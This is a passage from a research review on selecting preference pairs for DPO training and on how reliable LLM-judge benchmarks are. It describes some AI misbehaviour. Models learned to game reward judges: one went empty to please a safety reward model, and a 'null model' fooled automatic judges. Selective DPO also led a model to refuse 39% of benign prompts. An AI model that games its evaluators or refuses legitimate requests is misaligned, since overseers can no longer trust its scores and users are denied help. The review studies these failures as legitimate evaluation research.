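| BeeS over random pairs, Llama models | 4.9–10.1 | 3.3–6.7 |
| Selective DPO over plain DPO | 6.7–12.0 | 4.5–8.0 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the largest gains, but it could explain many of the differences between competing methods. A small gain is more credible when it recurs across datasets, as Qi and colleagues' did. However, models trained on four datasets but tested on the same 805 prompts don't provide four independent tests, because a method that those prompts happen to suit will benefit every time.

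### Training seeds and repeated answers

These standard errors describe one finished model. Retraining with the same method but a different random seed may change the score. No one seems to have counted how often papers on preference training report several seeds, and practice varies among the methods discussed here. The WPO results include the spread over five training runs, while Deng and colleagues ran each BeeS experiment once. Gao and colleagues used three seeds in the experiment judged by ArmoRM but give no spread for their main benchmark results.

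If two methods each vary by 1 point between runs, roughly as WPO did, the standard error of their difference rises from 1.5 to about 2.1 points, so a gain must be at least about 4 points to be significant. This estimate is slightly too high because the spread between runs already includes some of the randomness in the sampled answers.

Repeated training runs don't replace a standard error calculated over prompts because, as Wang points out, repeating the same test measures variation in the model but not in the choice of questions. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, which still used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in October 2026, makes the reverse mistake by treating its standard error of 1.50, against 1.54 for SimPO, as a sign of more stable performance. That error depends mainly on the win rate, the number of prompts and how decisive the judge is, so it doesn't measure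 whether another training run would give the same result.

Sampling several answers per prompt is an easy way to reduce the noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. However, repeated answers to one prompt should not be counted as if they came from separate prompts. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, notes that errors calculated to account for this can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

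With current judges, sampling more answers seems to be more useful than judging the same answers more times. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which combines three 2026 models as judges, sampling new answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same answers again. The judges also agreed closely with one another, but they could still be wrong, since they could all prefer the same style.

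### Tuning on the test benchmark

If a developer follows Gao and colleagues' suggestion to tune the share of pairs to keep on AlpacaEval 2, then reports the best score on the same benchmark, part of that score is luck. If five shares are equally good and the paired error is 1.5 points, the best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than it is. If the developer also tries five learning rates with each share, and these make no difference either, the best of the 25 runs will look about 2.1 points better than it is.

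The overlap in Gao and colleagues' own experiments is less direct. They chose to keep half of UltraFeedback based on earlier runs in which ArmoRM judged responses to AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts. The final test used a new judge, but the same prompts had already influenced the method. An inflation of 1 or 2 points is too small to explain Selective DPO's lead over plain DPO, but is about the size of its lead over WPO. Tuning on a separate set of prompts would avoid the problem.

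### A reward model that selects and evaluates

If the same reward model builds the training pairs and evaluates the result, its errors count as improvements. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of any gap in its scores is error. If training fully reproduces whatever earned the higher scores, a 1-point gain measured by that reward model would be a 0.5-point gain when measured by a scorer with unrelated errors.

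Errors can carry over to new answers in this way only if they follow a pattern, such as a bonus for lists, because a model can't learn to reproduce random ones. *Mixed Preference Optimization* has this problem because its reported scores come from the reward model that guided the training, but Gao and colleagues' runs with ArmoRM as the judge don't, because held-out scorers selected the pairs. Using a different evaluator helps only if it has different biases, and many evaluators favor longer answers.

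### A judge related to the labeller

Models from the GPT-4 family rated the responses in UltraFeedback and usually judge the benchmarks too, so a model trained on these ratings might score well because it has learned to produce responses that GPT-4 models rate highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, using each as both a source of training data and a judge.

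The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two trained models. Suppose each judge gives the model trained on that judge's data a win rate of 60%, while the other judge gives the same model 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the leakage score is 20%. With no leakage, the score would be zero.

For Mistral 7B and the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the results depended strongly on how the model learned from the data.

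| Training method | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers written by the related model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO on labels from the related model | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

The DPO row is the relevant one for preference pairs, because there the related model only decided which of two answers was better. Its score of 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 means the two judges' win rates for the same model differ by about 3 points. The negative scores in the last row suggest that a score this small may be noise.

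UltraFeedback could leak more than the DPO row suggests because it also contains some answers written by GPT-4. But plain DPO and most selection methods train on the same labels, so comparing them should cancel much of the bias. It would not cancel if a method kept mainly the pairs that best match GPT-4's preferences, as a filter based on how predictable the labels are might.

Errors from the judge also don't shrink as a benchmark adds prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) corrected standard errors to include variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The error should be smaller when two models are compared under the same judge, because part of it affects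 both.

### High scores without useful answers

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that ignores the question and always returns the same text, designed to confuse the automatic judge. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, when the best verified model had 57.5%, and scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They developed the text without using the benchmarks' own prompts.

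The length correction made this result worse by adding almost 10 points to the raw win rate of 76.9%, because the text was short. Texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, so ordinary persuasion rarely worked on the judge.

There is no reason to think that a method such as Selective DPO produces answers of this kind by accident. The attack required a deliberate search using the judge's responses, and offline DPO doesn't use the benchmark's judge in training. The attack does show that a high win rate alone doesn't prove that a model's answers are useful. Reading a sample of the answers would immediately expose a model that exploits the judge in this way.

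### Do the benchmarks still separate models?

Li, Chiang and colleagues measured how often a benchmark gives two models confidence intervals that don't overlap. Among 20 leading models from April 2024, the intervals were separate for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control, and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Differences of 0.1 in MT-Bench scores, which are common in this literature, are therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

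These figures don't show whether the benchmarks can separate the strongest models of 2026. By October 2024, the best verified model already won 82.6% of its Arena-Hard comparisons against a GPT-4 version from March 2023, which leaves newer models little room to score higher. The 7B to 9B models in selection experiments mostly score between 10% and 50%, so their scores still have room to rise.

These smaller models are harder to rank because researchers compare variants of the same model, whose scores are much closer together than those of 20 models from different developers. Selective DPO's 17.0% for Mistral is the highest Arena-Hard score in Gao and colleagues' comparison. SimPO scored 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 18.0%.

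## Do the gains hold on other base models and datasets, and against a random choice?

At least three other groups have rerun Selective DPO, each as a baseline for its own method. Pang and colleagues ran the most extensive tests, in the MixDPO paper, with GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, after training on UltraFeedback unless another dataset is listed.

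| Starting model | Length-controlled: plain DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO | Raw: plain DPO | Raw: Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 9.37 | 8.85 | 16.77 | 30.43 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 5.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 | 5.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 2.38 | 3.12 | 3.60 | 5.59 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.53 | 3.25 | 20.25 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT, on Argilla-7k | 2.90 | 3.59 | 12.17 | 5.22 |

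Gao and colleagues reported length-controlled gains over plain DPO of 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. In the rerun, both are small losses. The only large improvement left is in Llama's raw win rate, which rises by 13.7 points, about six times the standard error of the difference. Longer answers could explain this increase, but Pang and colleagues don't report lengths.

The results are similar on Arena-Hard, without a length correction. Selective DPO scored 20.5% for Llama and 10.2% for Mistral, compared with 20.4% and 10.0% for plain DPO. The original gains on Arena-Hard were 8.2 and 6.6 points.

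The result for Llama 3 8B Instruct looks like a failed run. Its raw win rate of 1.12%, about 9 wins in 805 prompts, is far below what a working chat model should achieve. Training may have degenerated, as it did in some of Deng and colleagues' runs with Instruct models. The difficulty scores may also have been wrong for this model. Gao and colleagues released scores for the SFT version of Llama 3 8B but not for the Instruct version, whose training set contains different answers. Pang and colleagues say only that they used the released scores.

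The scores should fit the other models, but there are further reasons for caution. The researchers were promoting a competing method. They tried several learning rates on Argilla-7k but don't list the Selective DPO settings for the main Llama and Mistral runs. Their tables are also inconsistent. Mistral's raw win rate with Selective DPO is 5.47% in one table, a small gain over DPO, and 3.73% in another, a small loss.

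The change of judge makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. Pang and colleagues took their plain DPO models for Llama and Mistral from the *SimPO* release, which is also the source of the DPO scores in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Llama's raw win rate rose from 15.5% under the old judge to 16.8% under the new one, GPT-4.1, while Mistral's fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. A stricter judge should lower both, so perhaps Pang and colleagues also generated the answers differently. Llama's length-controlled rate halved even though its raw rate rose slightly, so the length correction evidently also behaves differently with GPT-4.1.

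The rerun is therefore poor evidence that Selective DPO is worse than plain DPO. It more strongly suggests that the original gain depends on the setup, because the gain disappeared even where the model, dataset and difficulty scores should have been the same.

The runs by Qi and colleagues, judged by GPT-4o, were also unfavorable to Selective DPO, which never beat random pairs on length-controlled win rate. Those runs kept far less data than the method was designed for, but they are still relevant to anyone who hopes to use its ranking to choose a small subset.

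### Reruns of the other methods

No other group appears to have published a rerun of BeeS, so the evidence that it beats random selection comes from one group's experiments. Alignment potential has had one outside test, in the influence-function study, where it beat random selection.

Several groups have rerun the self-rewarding loop, and it seems to help much less when the starting model has already learned from outside preferences. The loop brought large gains to the 7B and 8B SFT models in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues started from models already trained on preference pairs and found small gains or losses.

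These reruns provide little evidence about selection within the loop because they don't include a random control. A suitable control would keep the judge's labels but pair two of the model's answers at random instead of the best with the worst.

### Random pairs in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the random choice. It studies online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new answers and a judge labels pairs of them. Labels from people are expensive, so researchers in active learning try to predict which pairs will teach the model the most and label only those.

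The active rule in this study has two stages. It first estimates the model's uncertainty about each prompt from $M$ sampled answers,

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

and keeps the prompts with the highest values. From these it takes the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margin. If three answers have implicit rewards of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.9, the judge receives the pair with 1.2 and −0.9. The margin has no sign at this stage because the pair has no label yet.

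As written, the uncertainty estimate sums log-probabilities over whole answers. Two answers with log-probabilities of −200 and −240 give an estimate of 220, and two with −80 and −100 give 90, even if the pairs differ only in length. The rule may therefore favour prompts that call for long answers, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B with prompts from UltraFeedback and the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-oriented Beaver, to three sizes of GPT-5. Both rules had the same labelling budget, and each setting used three random seeds. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate against the SFT model, using the same judge that supplied the labels, and the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

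The paper's tables cover 27 combinations of dataset, model and judge. Random pairs gave the higher win rate in 17 of them and the active rule in 10. The paper describes this as no consistent advantage for active selection, but the active rule did worse every time with GPT-5 judges.

| Data | Model | Judge | Random pairs (%) | Active rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
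| Harmlessness | Qwen 3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

In the harmlessness rows, the active rule had a lower win rate than random selection but left benchmark accuracy 0.2 to 1.1 points higher, possibly because it changed the models less.

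A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time goes into generating and scoring a pool of candidates. If people supplied the labels, three minutes of computation could be worthwhile for better pairs, but in most of these settings the active rule's pairs were no better than random ones.

### Rising win rates and falling ability

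A high win rate in these experiments did not guarantee a working model. With DeBERTa as the judge on harmlessness data, Qwen 3 1.7B trained on random pairs beat its SFT version in 97.9% of comparisons but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy. When the active rule chose the pairs, it won 96.7% and lost 2.1 points. Some models answered with text unrelated to the question.

Gemma 2B stopped answering when trained with Beaver, a safety reward model, as the judge. In a sample of 16 prompts, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. Beaver may have scored empty answers higher because they can't be harmful.

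Active selection had its clearest benefit with Gemma 2B on the harmlessness data. Random selection lowered the model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while active selection changed it by +0.1 and −0.4 points. The results with random pairs varied greatly between seeds, so the averages reflect collapses in some runs rather than a steady decline. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help reduce this variance in fragile models.

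The full tables make the protection look less dependable. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, Gemma lost over 9 points with both random and active selection. Llama 3.2 3B collapsed only with random selection in one setting and only with active selection in another. Across all 27 settings, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. If each of these losses reflects one or two failed seeds, the two methods differ by only a few runs out of 81 each, which could be chance.

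### Why offline filters are a separate question

The active rule chooses a pair before it is labelled, so it can't discard pairs with wrong labels. Most offline filters work on labelled pairs, and some of their benefit probably comes from removing bad labels. These filters also work on datasets in which other models wrote many of the answers, whereas every answer in online training comes from the current model. As Oh and colleagues argue, choosing among candidates helps less if they are all already relevant to the model.

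They also tested only one active rule, and only on models of up to 7B parameters trained with LoRA. Their uncertainty estimate may have led them to poor prompts even if favoring large margins was sound. Testing each stage alone would show which one caused the losses.

The study is relevant to the online version of BeeS, which Deng and colleagues compared only with training on all the new pairs. Their experiment differs from the study's because they applied the filter after labelling, but the study's results still make a comparison with randomly chosen pairs look necessary.

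### Five datasets and a filtered mixture

Judges and length matter less when the tests have checkable answers. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five preference datasets on 14 such benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code. They used SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and kept each model's training settings fixed across datasets.

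The datasets were UltraFeedback, HelpSteer (a smaller collection about helpfulness), Code-Preference-Pairs, and two general mixtures, TuluDPO and ORPO. TuluDPO, the largest at about 270,000 pairs, overlaps with UltraFeedback.

Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with an independent reward model. In the four datasets that aren't limited to code, its scores matched the labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The team then trained again without the mismatched pairs. Removing them is the mildest possible external-margin filter, with a threshold of zero. The figures are averages over the 14 benchmarks, in per cent.

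| Training data | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The filter helped in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. This is the best evidence so far that a simple margin filter also works on other datasets and beyond chat benchmarks. But the experiment had no control that removed an equal number of pairs at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on which pairs the filter removed. The choice of dataset had a larger effect than the filter. Llama scored 3.5 points higher with TuluDPO than with HelpSteer, although TuluDPO's size may account for some of that.

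The same filter improved different skills in the two models. Filtering TuluDPO raised Llama's scores by 4.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and by 0.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Qwen gained 0.8 points on TruthfulQA and 6.3 on MATH. A developer who tested only one base model, or only one of these skills, could misjudge what the filter does.

Djuhera and colleagues then built their own mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They used a 70B language model to rate each prompt's quality and difficulty and classify it by task. They kept a pair if the prompt was good, the reward model confirmed the label, and the chosen answer scored above the lowest quarter of its dataset. For the code dataset, the chosen answer had to score in the top fifth. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs. They later added 17,000 on mathematics and code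 and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning.

The final mixture of 190,000 pairs beat the full TuluDPO by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. It also beat it by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The mixture is 30% smaller and cuts a Llama training run from 11 GPU hours to 8, not counting the work of rating five datasets with a 70B model.

Much of the gain may come from something other than the elaborate ratings. The first version of the mixture, with 170,000 pairs, scored 54.2% for Llama and 60.5% for Qwen. Removing the contradicted pairs from TuluDPO did slightly better for Llama and equally well for Qwen. The mixture scored higher only after Djuhera and colleagues added the last 20,000 pairs, which they chose after seeing where the first version had done badly on the same benchmarks. The results on six extra models show that the gain holds for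 other models, but not whether it would hold on other benchmarks.

The paper's ablations support combining several criteria. When Djuhera and colleagues applied only the reward-model filter to the five datasets together, Llama scored 51.7% and Qwen 57.8%, both worse than with unfiltered TuluDPO, even though the same filter had improved every dataset separately. This is probably because pooling changed the balance of tasks. Llama's MATH score, for instance, was 13.8% with the filtered pool and 22.7% with TuluDPO. Training on the unfiltered pool would have shown whether this explanation is right, but the ablations don't include that test or one with a random 190,000 pairs from the pool.

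*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes, from theory and experiments on several tasks, that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. UltraMix's minimum score for the chosen answer fits with this finding. If the finding is right, filtering by margin alone is not enough. Pang and colleagues' contrary result on absolute quality comes only from pairs with tied ratings, from which a model can learn little through DPO whether the answers are good or bad.

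### Truthfulness and arithmetic after Selective DPO

Pang and colleagues' rerun also included six tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, and the effect of Selective DPO depended on the model.

| Model and test | SFT model (%) | Plain DPO (%) | Selective DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 47.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, average of six | 58.4 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
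| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 42.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38.5 | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B, average of six | 55.8 | 56.8 | 56.1 |

For Llama, dropping the hard half of UltraFeedback made no difference to these skills, but Mistral lost most of the improvement in truthfulness it had gained from plain DPO. The discarded pairs may have included many that teach a model to reject a plausible falsehood, which is a harder distinction than one of tone or format. But Mistral scored 3.2 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with Selective DPO than with plain DPO.

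In Gao and colleagues' runs, Mistral scored 16 points lower on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K with Selective DPO than with plain DPO. In the rerun, the two scores are only 2 points apart. The rerun's GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. The standard error would then be over 3 points, large enough to hide a small difference but not a 16-point drop. A different evaluation setup may have avoided the formatting problem behind part of the original drop.

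### Selecting safety pairs

Selection beats random choice more clearly in safety training. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) pooled 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets, in which the chosen answer is usually a refusal or a safe alternative. Half of the pairs come from CValues-English, so it dominates a random sample.

Their method, also called DOG-DPO, looks for pairs that teach different things. It runs each answer through the model, averages the internal states over the answer's tokens, and subtracts the rejected answer's average from the chosen one's. The resulting vector represents how the two answers differ. The method expresses these vectors using the main directions in the largest dataset, plus extra directions for features specific to each of the other datasets.

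It then builds the subset one pair at a time, favouring vectors that are large and unlike those already selected. For two pairs with signal strengths $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $K$, the quantity it tries to increase is the logarithm of

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1q_2K \\ q_1q_2K & q_2^2\end{pmatrix} = q_1^2q_2^2\,(1-K^2)$$

When both strengths are 1, two pairs with a similarity of 0.9 give 0.19, and two with a similarity of 0.1 give 0.99. A near-duplicate therefore adds almost nothing, however strong its signal. Filters that score each pair separately can't account for this.

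Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs with each method and trained two small models on them. Robustness is 100 minus the average percentage success rate of attacks from four benchmarks of harmful requests, many of which are disguised to get past a model's refusals.

| Training pairs | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 74.6 |
| Random 30,000 | 69.2 | 81.1 |
| Reward-model selection | 71.7 | 96.0 |
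| Selective DPO | 78.9 | 91.6 |
| DOG-DPO | 77.3 | 96.6 |
| All 259,000 | 74.4 | 97.7 |

For Llama, attacks succeeded 19% of the time after training on random pairs and 3% after training on DOG-DPO's selection. Selective DPO was far better than random for both models, unlike on chat data. The paper lists a single training seed, and some of Selective DPO's figures look unreliable. For example, its truthfulness and toxicity scores are identical for the two models, probably because of a copying error. But the gaps in robustness are large, and four other selection methods also beat random for both models.

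Variety among the pairs mattered as well as signal strength. When Zhang and colleagues chose pairs by signal strength alone, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, rose from 2.9% to 21.4%. They suggest that the strongest pairs are all easy and leave the model vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it. If so, keeping only the pairs with the largest margins is a risky way to build a small safety dataset.

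DOG-DPO also saves time because it needs no scorer training. Selecting the pairs and training Llama on them for three epochs took about 114 minutes, compared with 12.9 hours for training on the whole pool. Nearly all of the selection time was spent running the answers through the model once.

A model can become robust by refusing everything, so Zhang and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, Llama 3.2 3B refused 15.7% after DOG-DPO, 15.4% after Selective DPO and 16.0% after random selection. These differences are well within the sampling error. Both small models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about 0.3 points of their scores before preference training.

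Selective DPO made Llama 3.1 8B refuse too often. Trained with LoRA on the pairs the method selected, the model resisted every attack on three benchmarks but refused 39% of the benign prompts in one of them, WildJailbreak. Zhang and colleagues report no such failure for DOG-DPO or the random pairs. On the same benchmarks, attack success rates were 0% to 3.5% with DOG-DPO and 0.5% to 7% with the random pairs.

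The way Selective DPO ranks pairs could explain both its success here and its excessive refusals. It favours pairs with predictable labels, and in a safety dataset the most predictable pattern is that the refusal is preferred. Pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to an unnecessary refusal break that pattern, so the filter would discard them first. Counting the refusals among the chosen answers in the kept and discarded pairs would test this explanation without further training.
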